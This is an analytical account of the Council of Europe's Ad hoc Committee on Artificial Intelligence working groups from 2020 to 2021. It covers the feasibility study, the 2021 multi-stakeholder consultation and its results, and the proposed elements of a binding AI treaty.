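# The working groups of the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), 2020–2021

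## The three groups' mandates and the feasibility study

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg that has worked since 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union and larger, with 47 member states in 2020, including Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and about 830 million inhabitants. Its strongest legal tool is the treaty. Government experts draft the text, and the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body in which every member government has a seat, adopts it. Each state then decides whether to ratify the treaty, even if it voted for it, and the treaty binds only the states that do. Countries outside Europe can often join a treaty by invitation. The best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which individuals can enforce before the European Court of Human Rights.

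On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). It asked CAHAI to examine, through broad consultations, whether a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI, based on the Council of Europe's existing standards, was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI's role was to advise governments on whether to pursue a treaty, and it had no mandate to negotiate one.

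### Three working groups

CAHAI agreed to divide its work among three groups. In a paper on working methods, the Council of Europe secretariat presented working groups, which other committees had used, as a way to speed up CAHAI's work. Two groups received their mandates at the plenary of 6–8 July 2020, and the third began work in January 2021.

The Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG) had the widest brief. Its first task, under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG)* (2020), was to contribute to the feasibility study. Its experts had to analyse how states' and companies' use of AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, identify high-risk and high-opportunity applications, and prepare proposals to support human rights risk assessments. They also had to help plan the consultation with outsiders. CAHAI also asked the group for "proposals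 for a specific legal instrument regulating artificial intelligence", an odd request for a feasibility exercise because no one had yet established that such an instrument was needed. The group's term ran from July 2020 to December 2021, with two meetings in 2020 and more in 2021 if the plenary agreed.

The Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG) worked to a list of deadlines. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG)* (2020) required:

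- a map of stakeholders by September 2020;
- a review of relevant developments elsewhere by October;
- a method and templates for consultations inside member states, and a calendar of thematic consultations, by November;
- a first consultative document by December;
- an analysis of the replies to online consultations at some point in 2021.

The group's original term, however, ran only from June 2020 to January 2021, which left little time for the last item. CAHAI extended the term, and the CAHAI-COG was still meeting in June 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020), the December 2020 plenary agreed that all three groups would continue through 2021 with updated tasks. The plenary also postponed its detailed discussion of the public consultation to an extra meeting in February, so the CAHAI-COG's main work had not yet started in January.

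The Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG) was scheduled last because its work was to build on the feasibility study. The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference of the Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG)* gave it all of 2021, with three meetings and a fourth if necessary. The group had to propose elements and provisions of a legal framework, based on the study's principles and policy options, and develop specific proposals for the areas that states and other stakeholders considered risky.

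Each group had up to 20 experts designated by member states, plus any participants and observers willing to contribute, and chose its own chairs. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) lists Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry as chair of the CAHAI-PDG and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry as co-chair. Victoria Alsina and Andrey Neznamov led the CAHAI-COG. Peggy Valcke, a Belgian law professor and CAHAI's vice-chair, co-chaired the CAHAI-LFG. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired CAHAI itself.

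The circle around the governments was wide. In the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021), a factsheet from April of that year, the total comes to 129 representatives. Only the 47 member states were members of the committee. The others were:

- six observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States);
- 24 of the Council's own bodies;
- nine international organisations, including the European Commission, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the OECD and UNESCO;
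- 26 "internet companies";
- 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

The company list includes Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, as well as trade associations, one of which, the telecoms association ETNO, appears twice. The civil society list includes Access Now and Human Rights Watch, but also the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body. New observers needed unanimous approval in the plenary. If an applicant failed to get it, CAHAI referred the application to the Committee of Ministers, as it did with Together Against Cybercrime International in December 2020.

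For the CAHAI-PDG and the CAHAI-LFG, the Council's budget covered online meetings and the chairs' attendance at physical ones. Other participants' institutions had to pay for them to attend physical meetings. The CAHAI-COG was expected to work mostly online, and its terms have no clause on costs. The plenaries of December 2020 and February 2021 took place online, so the requirement to pay for attendance probably cost smaller organisations little at that stage.

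### Drafting the study

The CAHAI-PDG held its first meeting online on 21 and 22 September 2020, and the plenary was due to vote on the group's text in mid-December. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, said the writing took four months.

Chapters went to those who volunteered. The Council of Europe's allocation table, *Sub-Group drafting process*, lists the secretariat for the introduction, the scope and the survey of the Council's earlier work (chapters 1, 2 and 4), and pairs of states as leads for the rest. The pairs appear to have been Russia and Ireland for risks and opportunities (chapter 3), Hungary and Switzerland for the mapping of existing law (chapter 5), Germany and Hungary for the principles (chapter 7), Belgium and Poland for the legal options (chapter 8), and the United Kingdom and Mexico (an observer state) for compliance (chapter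 9). This fits with Homo Digitalis's (2020) report that it took part in chapters 3, 7 and 8.

Other states, Council bodies, companies and NGOs also signed up as contributors or reviewers. If the pairing above is right, thirteen joined the chapter on risks and only seven joined Chapter 5, on existing law, including Estonia, Canada and the OECD. The case for new law depends on Chapter 5. The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel, which later criticised its gap analysis, were not among the seven.

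Chapter 6 of the feasibility study was meant to report the results of consulting outsiders, but it is a single paragraph because that consultation would take place only in 2021. The Committee of Ministers had asked for an examination "on the basis of broad multi-stakeholder consultations", and CAHAI reached its view on feasibility before holding the main one. The only companies and NGOs that had a say were those already participating in CAHAI.

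### Risks, existing law and gaps

In its *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI treated "AI" as a blanket term and declined to define it closely. A precise technical definition would soon become outdated, and a vague one would let states apply the rules differently. The committee took a broad, technology-neutral approach for the time being and left the definition to the CAHAI-LFG.

The chapter on risks starts with the features that set AI apart from other technologies. One is scale, since a system with an error rate close to zero still harms thousands of people if an authority applies it to millions. Another is opacity, which makes it hard to trace an outcome or to say which of the many companies and agencies involved should be held responsible. Systems that learn from the results of their own decisions can also entrench their bias.

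The drafters then went through the rights in the ECHR and the European Social Charter. Some tools for predicting reoffending rely on traits that a suspect shares with other people, such as address, income or nationality, which is hard to reconcile with individual sentencing. Employers use AI to monitor staff and distribute work, and can use it to detect attempts to form a union. The drafters saw risks to democracy in deepfakes, the illegal micro-targeting of voters and the power of a few private platforms. They also worried about the rule of law when defendants cannot challenge a result because nobody can explain it.

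The feasibility study weighed the risks of AI against its benefits, such as medical diagnosis and the detection of biased human decisions. Because of these benefits, CAHAI recommended a risk-based approach. Under this approach, an application that poses no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law should face no additional rules. One that poses significant or unknown risks, with no adequate safeguard in existing law, might need special restrictions or, where essential, a ban or moratorium (a "red line"). Possible red lines included remote biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance, social scoring and covert manipulation. CAHAI added that assessors should consider whether not using AI would be riskier.

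CAHAI had commissioned two surveys of existing rules and guidance. Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin reviewed international instruments in data protection, health, democracy and justice. Many applied to AI in part, but none dealt comprehensively with its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 116 ethics documents and found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement on how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. CAHAI also polled its members and observers. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted laws on specific AI systems, in areas such as the testing of autonomous cars. The European Court of Human Rights had no case law on AI,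 and CAHAI knew of no pending case.

CAHAI concluded that there was no legal vacuum, but that there were gaps:

- Existing rights are broad, and courts may struggle to apply them to AI. The right to a fair trial, for example, does not spell out a right to inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced.
- No explicit legal guarantee covers human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability in general. Convention 108+, the Council's modernised data protection treaty, applies only to personal data. Its protection against automated decisions covers only those that a machine takes alone, so a hurried human glance at the file may be enough to escape it.
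- Developers and deployers have too few duties to ensure that their systems work and that their staff are competent. Damage to elections or institutions often has no individual victim who could go to court.
- Companies face uncertainty about what the law requires of them.
- Different national rules make it harder to deal with effects that cross borders, and may hamper trade in AI products.

An online shop might raise its prices for users of a certain web browser because they are willing to pay more. This may well be unfair, but choice of browser is not a protected characteristic under discrimination law.

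### Principles, rights and duties

To fill the gaps, the drafters proposed nine principles, each with a list of rights for individuals and obligations for states. The table gives one or two examples of each from the Council of Europe study.

| Principle | Rights | State obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | To know that one is dealing with an AI system; to refuse if dignity is at stake | Reserve for humans the tasks that would violate dignity if machines did them |
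| Prevention of harm | Physical and mental integrity | Ensure that systems meet safety, security and robustness requirements |
| Freedom and autonomy | To contest an AI-informed decision and have a person review it | Require human oversight that fits the risk |
| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | Equal treatment, also where several grounds of discrimination combine | Arrange independent audits for discriminatory effects before deployment |
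| Transparency and explainability | A meaningful explanation of how a system works and affects one's interests | Require records that allow a later audit |
| Data protection and privacy | Private life; integrity in the face of profiling and emotion recognition | Protect people from AI-driven mass surveillance |
| Accountability and responsibility | An effective remedy against public and private actors | Ensure that authorities can audit private systems |
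| Democracy | Free elections without deception or manipulation | Set binding rules for public procurement of AI |
| Rule of law | A fair trial, with insight into AI-informed decisions | Keep AI from interfering with judges' decisions |

The lists mix settled law with new ideas. They include the right to a fair trial, which has been in the ECHR from the start, and a new right to choose contact with a human being "rather than a robot". At the December plenary, the Netherlands and Sweden asked for a clear line between the two categories (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report*, 2021). The Dutch delegation also wanted proof that any new right was necessary, useful and proportionate, and the final text includes that test. Russia wanted to put the entire chapter in square brackets, which mark text that is not yet agreed. The chair reminded delegations that the CAHAI-LFG would develop the chapter further.

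Liability for damage was also contentious. Finland doubted that it was a human rights matter, and the Netherlands thought the existing rules were sufficient. CAHAI kept a short passage with points to consider if the Committee of Ministers decided to address the question.

### Which legal form?

States could amend existing treaties. An additional protocol to the ECHR would be the strongest commitment, and people would not have to wait for the right case to reach the Court. But a protocol is poorly suited to detailed requirements, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the Court was already overloaded. Updating Convention 108+ or the Convention on Cybercrime would make use of existing supervisory networks. However, each of those treaties covers a narrow subject, so states would have to amend several of them, and they had finished revising the data protection treaty only in 2018.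 The feasibility study also considered doing both, with principles in the protocol and details in the updated treaties, but identified the time this would take as the main problem.

A new treaty could be a convention or a framework convention, both of which bind the states that ratify them. A convention typically creates concrete rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states to turn them into national law, so individuals usually cannot rely on it directly. CAHAI said a new treaty could harmonise rules, provide legal certainty, build trust in products from abroad and attract non-European states. The committee also noted that detailed obligations might be premature, that rigid rules could put states off or hold back useful research, and that nobody could predict when a treaty would enter into force. Without support from states such as the observers,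 a treaty might even fragment international rules further. One way to avoid the rigidity was to agree on a general treaty first and add protocols later, as the Council had done in biomedicine, where a protocol to the Oviedo Convention prohibits human cloning. This would make the rules more complicated, and each protocol would need separate ratification.

Non-binding texts (recommendations, manuals, codes of conduct, quality labels) are quick to adopt and easy to revise. CAHAI thought them a useful supplement but insufficient on their own, because they lack effective enforcement and cannot replace states' duty under the ECHR to protect people's rights. It preferred to combine a binding treaty containing general rules for all sectors with further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors.

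### Compliance

Whatever the form, somebody has to check that AI systems follow the rules. In chapter 9 the drafters offered five mechanisms as a toolkit:

- human rights due diligence, including impact assessments, for which the Council could provide a uniform model;
- certification and quality labels, voluntary for low-risk systems and possibly mandatory for riskier ones, with an expiry date;
- regular independent audits of systems or of whole organisations;
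- regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new products under a regulator's supervision;
- automated monitoring that runs alongside a system, for instance where the risk is significant.

States would choose which of these checks to make compulsory and whom to put in charge of them. CAHAI wanted systems checked before deployment and throughout their life, because they change. It also wanted legal safeguards to prevent companies from using certificates to avoid liability claims. Internationally, a committee of the parties might monitor how states apply the treaty, and an observatory might track the treaty's effects.

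Russia opposed two ideas from chapter 8, a European benchmarking institute and a single certification body, arguing that AI applications differ too much for common standards. The engineering association IEEE replied that the US standards agency NIST had already benchmarked facial recognition. Both ideas stayed in the text as possibilities.

### From gaps to a treaty

The gap analysis is a good argument for changing the law, but a further argument is needed to show that the change should be a treaty, and its strength depends on the gap. It is strongest for cross-border effects, since no state can harmonise the law alone. A court that hears individual complaints is of limited help against harm to elections or institutions, so new legislation seems necessary there, though it could be national. The vagueness of existing rights is weaker support for a treaty, since CAHAI itself thought it "not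 unlikely" that the Court could read some of the proposed rights into the ECHR as it stands.

Most of the evidence is about gaps in legal texts. There were no AI cases to draw on, so the drafters could not point to anyone who had taken a complaint about an AI system to the European Court of Human Rights and lost because no suitable rule existed. This is to be expected with a new technology and a slow court, so it should not count heavily against them. But they also did not compare how binding and voluntary rules had worked in practice. They argued against relying on voluntary rules because compliance depends on goodwill and companies' interests can diverge from those of the people affected. This is plausible, but it does not show that a treaty would do better.

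CAHAI advised that a new treaty should not be "overly prescriptive", even though its first complaint about existing rights was that they are too general to help people who face AI systems. More states are likely to ratify a looser treaty, but it would do less to address that complaint. Ratification is not a formality, as Convention 108+, which CAHAI considered particularly important for AI, had still not entered into force.

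Several governments raised related objections at the plenary of 15–17 December 2020, which more than 200 people attended online, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel called the gap analysis unclear and wanted a more thorough one, while Switzerland thought the analysis reasonable for a study of that length. The Dutch delegation argued that an instrument's effectiveness is a separate question from whether it is binding, and proposed working from the bottom up to learn which rules were needed and at what level. Germany answered that effectiveness is closely tied to legal certainty, which called for a new AI-specific instrument. The Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel asked that the conclusion present the options as equal alternatives. Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia supported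 a binding instrument, possibly with non-binding ones beside it. The chair warned that too many options might leave the committee with nothing to deliver.

The feasibility study used tentative wording as a compromise. An appropriate framework "will likely consist" of binding and non-binding instruments, and the elements that CAHAI would go on to develop "could include" a binding instrument. The plenary adopted the study unanimously with this wording and sent it on towards the Committee of Ministers. Governments still had to decide whether to have a treaty at all, which kind, how to define AI, which new rights to accept and whether to deal with liability.

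The Council of Europe report of the meeting described the compromise as an agreement that CAHAI "should focus its work" on the elements of a legal framework. The feasibility study instead invites the Committee of Ministers to instruct CAHAI to do so. In February 2021 one delegation asked for the report to be corrected to match the study's wording, which left it to the ministers to order the next step.

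## Consulting governments, companies and civil society

CAHAI held two surveys. The first went only to its own members, participants and observers. It opened on 6 December 2019, about two weeks after the committee's first plenary, and closed in two stages, in February and September 2020. The feasibility study's count of national AI strategies came from this survey. The second survey, in spring 2021, was the main consultation of outsiders. The Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG) had spent the autumn of 2020 planning a much larger consultation than the one that took place.

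### From forty tools to one questionnaire

According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020), the CAHAI-COG had 13 members from states and 10 from participants and observers. At its first meeting, in October 2020, it set up two subgroups, one that listed whom to consult and one that listed ways of consulting them. Francesca Fanucci, who represented the Conference of INGOs (the Council's assembly of international NGOs), coordinated the first, and Veronica Cretu of Moldova coordinated the second.

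Member states named more than 220 organisations and people. The CAHAI-COG then polled its own members to sort a list of international stakeholders into "top" and "normal" priority. It decided against a "low" category because everyone had a right to be heard. Top-priority stakeholders were to get meetings or interviews as well as a questionnaire. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Elon Musk were top priority, while Amazon, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were normal. Members had discussed criteria such as influence, interest and readiness to take part, but the group did not explain individual placements.

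The second subgroup collected more than 40 tools, from expert interviews and joint drafting to a European "AI day" held in many places at once. Outside experts and the secretariat advised using no more than three. In November the group learned that it had to deliver its results to CAHAI by early June 2021 so that the Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG) could use them. It therefore offered the plenary two calendars. The longer one ran through 2021 and consulted one type of stakeholder at a time. The shorter one, from February to May, still included separate questionnaires for different groups, online meetings with top-priority stakeholders, interviews with well-known individuals and a website where citizens could answer a general questionnaire.

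Both calendars included consultations within member states, which the CAHAI-COG considered key. It drafted advice for the more than 25 states it expected to help. Each state would name a public agency as its contact point and put the same questions to its stakeholders, so that the group could compare the answers. States could add their own questions and methods.

CAHAI dropped most of this. According to the Council of Europe's *Plan d'action pour la consultation multipartite* (2021), the plenary adopted an action plan on 26 February 2021 that the secretariat had drafted with guidance from CAHAI's Bureau and the co-chairs of two working groups. The slides of the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Multi-Stakeholder Consultation Action Plan* describe a single "one-size-fits-all" online survey for institutions and mention no meetings, interviews or public event. Individuals could not take part, although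 even the shorter calendar had included citizens. Each state could decide whether to hold a domestic consultation and whether to translate the survey. The stakeholder map remained in use as an invitation list, and CAHAI kept the promise to publish the replies and an analysis.

Limited time and money probably explain most of the cuts. The CAHAI-COG had complained in December that it did not know the limits it was working under, and had asked for them in writing.

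### The questionnaire and who answered it

The group had condensed the draft feasibility study into a "long list" of seven themes and 23 issues. The co-chairs of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG) and the secretariat had advised against consulting on the full study, which was not a draft law and still needed the ministers' approval. The CAHAI-PDG then prepared a form with 50 questions.

An early sample questionnaire included a question on why existing binding instruments were not sufficient, but none on whether they were sufficient. The final form corrected this with separate questions on each point. However, it still included a question on which sectors needed "a binding legal instrument", with no box for "none".

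The survey opened on 30 March 2021 and closed on 9 May, ten days after the original deadline. Twenty-two questions used a rating scale, 20 of them from complete disagreement to full agreement and two from "not useful" to "highly useful". Most others asked respondents to choose from a list, often up to three or five items, and the open questions had character limits. The survey was restricted to institutions, but the form still had an option to answer "in your personal capacity". This option appears in *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), the published reply of Global Partners Digital, a London-based NGO.

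CAHAI received 260 replies. The figures here come from the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), dated 17 June, which the secretariat wrote with the help of Marc-Antoine Dilhac, an outside expert. Of the respondents, 234 were based in Europe, 17 in North America, seven in Asia and one each in South America and Africa. Civil society accounted for 31%, government and public administration for 28%, academia for 20% and private business for 19%. The internet technical community sent four replies. The secretariat called this sufficiently representative because the community had only six really significant players, but four replies are weak support for that conclusion.

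### Definition, bans and existing law

Of the respondents, 48.5% wanted a simple, technologically neutral definition of AI, 16.5% wanted no definition, 13.5% wanted one focused on automated decision-making and 4.6% wanted one focused on machine learning. Supporters of a broad definition feared that a narrow one would miss harms or soon be out of date. Those who preferred a definition focused on automated decision-making thought a broad one would make the law too vague to apply, and others replied that AI systems do not really make decisions. The form's example of a neutral definition described machines that reproduce human cognitive abilities, and several respondents objected that machines can at most simulate them.

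Respondents saw the greatest risks in justice and law enforcement. The applications they most often picked as risky were the scoring of people (166 respondents), facial recognition for the police (164) and the analysis of employees' emotions (129). They saw the greatest promise in healthcare, but few explained how better diagnosis protects human rights, beyond being beneficial in general.

If a system has been proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy or the rule of law, 55% would ban it and 6% would not. A large group, 34%, chose "other", and few of them explained why. One government proposed banning systems that violate rights by design, and giving developers of other systems a chance to correct them first. Three further questions combined the size of a possible harm with its probability:

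| Preferred response | Severe and likely | Minor and likely | Severe but unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 29% | 4% | 7% |
| Moratorium | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Binding law | 52% | 58% | 61% |
| Self-regulation | 5% | 28% | 13% |

Support for binding law is lowest in the first column because 40% of respondents wanted something stricter. The secretariat concluded that respondents favoured binding regulation "regardless of the level of risk". But the form did not ask about harms that are both minor and unlikely, for which the secretariat expected more support for self-regulation.

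About 76% of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies was more efficient than government regulation, and 85% disagreed that it was sufficient. Most respondents (74%) also disagreed that the existing binding and non-binding instruments were sufficient in combination, although half of all respondents only "rather" disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that these instruments provide a basis but no effective protection.

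In its conclusions, the secretariat cited the same 74% as support for a new legally binding instrument. The figure does not establish that support, because someone who wanted a better recommendation or a stronger national law would also have disagreed that existing instruments were sufficient. Respondents were not asked directly whether the Council of Europe should adopt a treaty. The answers on risk are better evidence that respondents wanted binding rules of some kind, but they do not show who respondents thought should make them. The European Commission had published its own proposal for an AI regulation on 21 April, while the survey was running.

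### Rights, facial recognition and liability

The form then listed possible elements of a legal framework. Most received more than 80% support. The table shows a selection and combines those who "fully" and "rather" agreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Indifferent or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human judge should be able to review any decision by an AI system in court proceedings | 93% | 3% | 3% |
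| People should have a right to a meaningful explanation of algorithmic decisions | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| People should have a right to demand human review | 85% | 6% | 8% |
| Authorities should always have access to the code for external audits | 82% | 10% | 7% |
| Someone should always be responsible for reviewing algorithmic decisions, in public bodies and companies | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Public bodies should meet higher transparency standards than private ones | 67% | 26% | 7% |
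| The use of facial recognition in public spaces should be prohibited | 53% | 25% | 22% |

Before the survey opened, one delegation put its disagreement with the wording of the last statement on record at the February plenary, according to the Council of Europe report of the meeting. The statement is broad, since it does not distinguish between a camera that scans a crowd for suspects and a gate that checks a passenger's passport. Among respondents, 82% agreed that a human should check the results before they affect someone's freedom.

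Sixty percent of respondents supported a specific liability regime for AI, which Finland and the Netherlands had questioned in 2020. Only 9% opposed it, but 30% had no opinion. In the comments, some respondents preferred to adapt existing liability rules because AI is used in such different settings. Others wanted developers and deployers to bear the burden of proving that their systems caused no harm. One company suggested a European fund to compensate victims quickly.

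Of the five compliance mechanisms in the feasibility study, respondents favoured impact assessments most. Sixty per cent found them highly useful and 79% wanted them in a binding instrument. The figures for audits were 57% and 69%. Forty-eight per cent wanted certification in a binding instrument, and the same share wanted automated monitoring in one. Respondents were almost evenly split on regulatory sandboxes, with 40% favouring a binding instrument and 38% a non-binding one. Some respondents doubted the value of certifying a system that keeps changing and preferred regular reports on its effects.

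### How much weight the figures can bear

Nine in ten of the 260 respondents were based in Europe. They were self-selected, so their answers cannot be used to estimate the views of European institutions, let alone the public. Each reply counted equally, whether it came from a ministry or a small association, so the totals depend on which groups were most active.

This matters more for some questions than for others. Review by a human judge had the support of 243 respondents. Even if the other 17 had all been companies, two thirds of the companies would still have been in favour. The facial recognition result depends much more on who responded. If all 80 civil society organisations supported a ban, only 57 of the other 180 respondents did, and a survey with more companies and ministries might have produced the opposite result.

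Some replies may also share a common source. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which represented the Conference of INGOs in CAHAI, published a guide with draft answers and asked readers to pass it on (ECNL, 2021). Such campaigns are a normal part of public consultations. Repetition does not make a good argument weaker, but it does make percentages harder to interpret, because ten replies from one template are not ten independent opinions. It is unclear how many organisations used the guide.

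The secretariat did not break its percentages down by stakeholder group, but it cited the 74% and wrote that all sectors, "including government organisations", overwhelmingly supported a binding instrument. About 68 respondents had not disagreed that existing law was sufficient. In principle, they could have included nearly all of the 73 public bodies, which is very unlikely but cannot be ruled out from the total alone. CAHAI published the replies in full, in three volumes, so others could count them by group.

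The open answers do show some differences between groups. Representatives of states tended to see more promise in public administration or finance than in environmental uses. Civil society organisations used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times, public bodies just under 20 times and companies about ten. More civil society organisations than companies responded, and any text copied from a template would inflate the count, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in priorities.

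The secretariat aimed to present the range of opinion "as neutrally and comprehensively as possible". Its summaries of the open answers mostly do this, but its descriptions of the numbers are less even-handed. It called the 48.5% for a neutral definition of AI a "vast majority", although it was less than half. On facial recognition, where supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, it found "no consensus". The CAHAI-COG went further when it reviewed the draft on 22 and 23 June. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), members agreed that there was no clear majority for or against a ban. They had good reason to be cautious about that result, but the same caution should have applied to the result on the definition.

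### What CAHAI and civil society made of the results

The Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, the web page for the survey, describes the analysis as a "non-binding support tool" for the CAHAI-LFG. Timing also limited its influence. When the CAHAI-COG discussed the draft, the CAHAI-LFG had already met three times and examined a first set of model provisions. On 21 May the foreign ministers had reaffirmed that the Council was working towards a binding instrument with general rules for all sectors. The consultation could still affect the details, but the general direction was largely settled. At the July plenary, the Council of Europe reported, CAHAI took note of the final analysis and told the CAHAI-LFG and the CAHAI-PDG to take the results into account.

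Many respondents complained that the form was too rigid, with too few options and too little space. The secretariat answered that limited options force respondents to set priorities, which is more useful to drafters. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to Council Of Europe consultation on a legal framework* (2021) called for more opportunities to take part, including for people outside Europe.

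Civil society organisations saw the survey results as a mandate. In September, ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) described civil society's positions in the survey as "unequivocal" and asked in its title whether states would listen. On 3 December, the day after CAHAI finished its work, ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021) said that the committee's recommendations "fall far short" of what human rights, democracy and the rule of law require.

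## Choosing the elements of a treaty

The Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG) had to work out what a treaty on AI might contain before governments had decided to negotiate one. Peggy Valcke chaired it with Riccardo Villa of the Italian foreign ministry. They told the plenary in June 2021 that the group planned five meetings between February and November, although its mandate had provided for three or four (Valcke and Villa 2021, *Progress Report*). Experts from 22 member states took part, most of them from justice or foreign ministries. The Netherlands and Sweden, which had questioned the case for a binding instrument in 2020, had experts in the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG) but not in the Legal Frameworks Group. Their absence may have made agreement easier, though both could still object in the plenary.

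At its first meeting the CAHAI-LFG set up seven sub-working groups, based on the feasibility study:

1. scope and basic principles;
2. human value, dignity, autonomy and freedoms;
3. non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity;
4. democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial;
5. accountability and transparency;
6. "red lines", the applications that states should ban or suspend;
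7. cooperation, compliance and follow-up.

The first five reported at the April meeting. The last two, on bans and enforcement, started only after that meeting. They presented preliminary results around 1 June, and the group sent the work back for revision. These two subjects therefore got the least time, although they were among the most contentious.

In April the group also asked the secretariat to write model provisions in the usual form of Council of Europe treaties. The confidential document let the experts see how the ideas from the first five sub-groups would fit together as legal text and where they overlapped. Valcke and Villa stressed that it was not a basis for negotiating a treaty and that the plenary would not receive it as the group's result. The plenary would instead receive a description of the chosen elements, with their legal and policy context.

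Describing elements instead of drafting articles fit CAHAI's advisory mandate. Some elements might still end up in non-binding texts, and the co-chairs acknowledged that selecting them involved political as well as technical choices. Draft articles would probably have drawn delegations into bargaining over wording before their governments had agreed to negotiate. But descriptions can hide disagreement, because a government can accept that a treaty should "address" a subject without accepting any particular rule about it.

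### Six questions for the plenary

By June the group agreed that a treaty needed a clear, general definition of an AI system, perhaps based on the OECD's. It had also ruled out obliging states to make developers and users of AI criminally responsible. Six other matters seemed too political to settle without guidance from the plenary. CAHAI set out the answers it had reached in the elements paper, which it adopted at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The Committee of Ministers received the text as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022).

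The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, but the same dual-use image recognition system can guide a drone and monitor a car park. A treaty that did not address dual use would create uncertainty about the civilian uses of such systems, but one that did would come close to a field where the Council has no authority. CAHAI postponed the decision, adding national security to the open questions and noting "possible difficulties".

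**Risk classes.** The treaty could contain common requirements for assessing risk or oblige each state to set up its own system. National systems would be easier to fit into existing law, but two states might then classify the same product differently. CAHAI leaned towards common rules. It wanted the treaty to provide for a classification method with categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and thought some criteria might need to be in the treaty itself.

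**Research.** The secretariat had proposed provisions modelled on the Oviedo Convention, the Council's treaty on biomedicine. States would promote AI research but must require an ethics review before it began, and the treaty would call on them to set up specialised ethics committees. Such a review could catch dangerous projects early, but much AI research, unlike medical trials, involves no human subjects, so a general duty might impose a lot of paperwork for little protection. The elements paper includes neither the review nor the committees, but CAHAI kept the proposal's provisions on freedom of research within limits, regulatory sandboxes and public debate.

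**Civil liability.** A common obligation would give victims similar protection in every country, but national liability law already covers most cases and varies widely between states. CAHAI acknowledged that domestic law would generally apply and recommended further examination of whether states needed "a common basic approach", leaving the question roughly where it had been in the feasibility study.

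Valcke and Villa saw democracy as an area where a Council of Europe treaty could add something, because it falls clearly within the organisation's mandate. They found the risks to democracy harder to define than those to human rights. CAHAI proposed that the treaty address AI's influence on public opinion, its possible chilling effects and the power of online platforms. It suggested leaving micro-targeting, profiling and deepfakes to sectoral instruments. This kept the treaty general but left the most concrete threats to elections to instruments that nobody had yet commissioned.

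**Public administration.** The group discussed whether to write separate rules for healthcare, education, social services and immigration. Specific rules would be more useful to a benefits office or a hospital, but they would make the treaty long and quickly outdated. CAHAI chose general rules for public administration, alongside law enforcement and the courts, and again left the details to sectoral instruments.

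### What the elements paper proposed

CAHAI now recommended a "legally binding transversal instrument", whereas the feasibility study had said only that the elements "could include" one. Part II of the elements paper, which the CAHAI-LFG prepared, describes this treaty. It would apply to the design, development and application of AI systems by public and private actors, with a focus on systems that might endanger human rights, democracy or the rule of law. CAHAI said that states outside Europe should be able to join, and cited as precedents the Convention on Cybercrime, with 66 parties, and the data protection treaty Convention 108, with 55.

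The treaty would define at least six terms: "artificial intelligence system", "lifecycle", "AI provider", "AI user", "AI subject" and "unlawful harm". CAHAI asked for definitions that were compatible with those in other instruments, precise enough for lawyers and abstract enough to remain valid as the technology changes.

CAHAI recommended tailoring existing rights to AI only where careful examination showed that they gave people too little protection. Where new provisions were necessary, it tended to favour a combination of direct rights for individuals and obligations on states. A direct right gives people something definite to claim, while an obligation requires the state to change its law and practice. CAHAI thought that using both would lead states to apply the treaty more uniformly.

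All AI systems would have to meet minimum requirements, for instance on transparency, so that assessors could determine how risky they were. Further duties would increase with the risk and would cover equal treatment, data governance, robustness, cybersecurity, explainability, accountability and human oversight.

For the highest level of risk, the treaty would "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial ban or moratorium. CAHAI singled out biometric systems that identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, particularly if they lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services. Covert manipulation, a possible red line in the feasibility study, is not among these examples. An unacceptable risk would lead to a ban only if there were an objective basis for finding the risk and no other feasible, equally efficient way to reduce it. The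 state would also need a procedure for lifting the ban if the risk fell.

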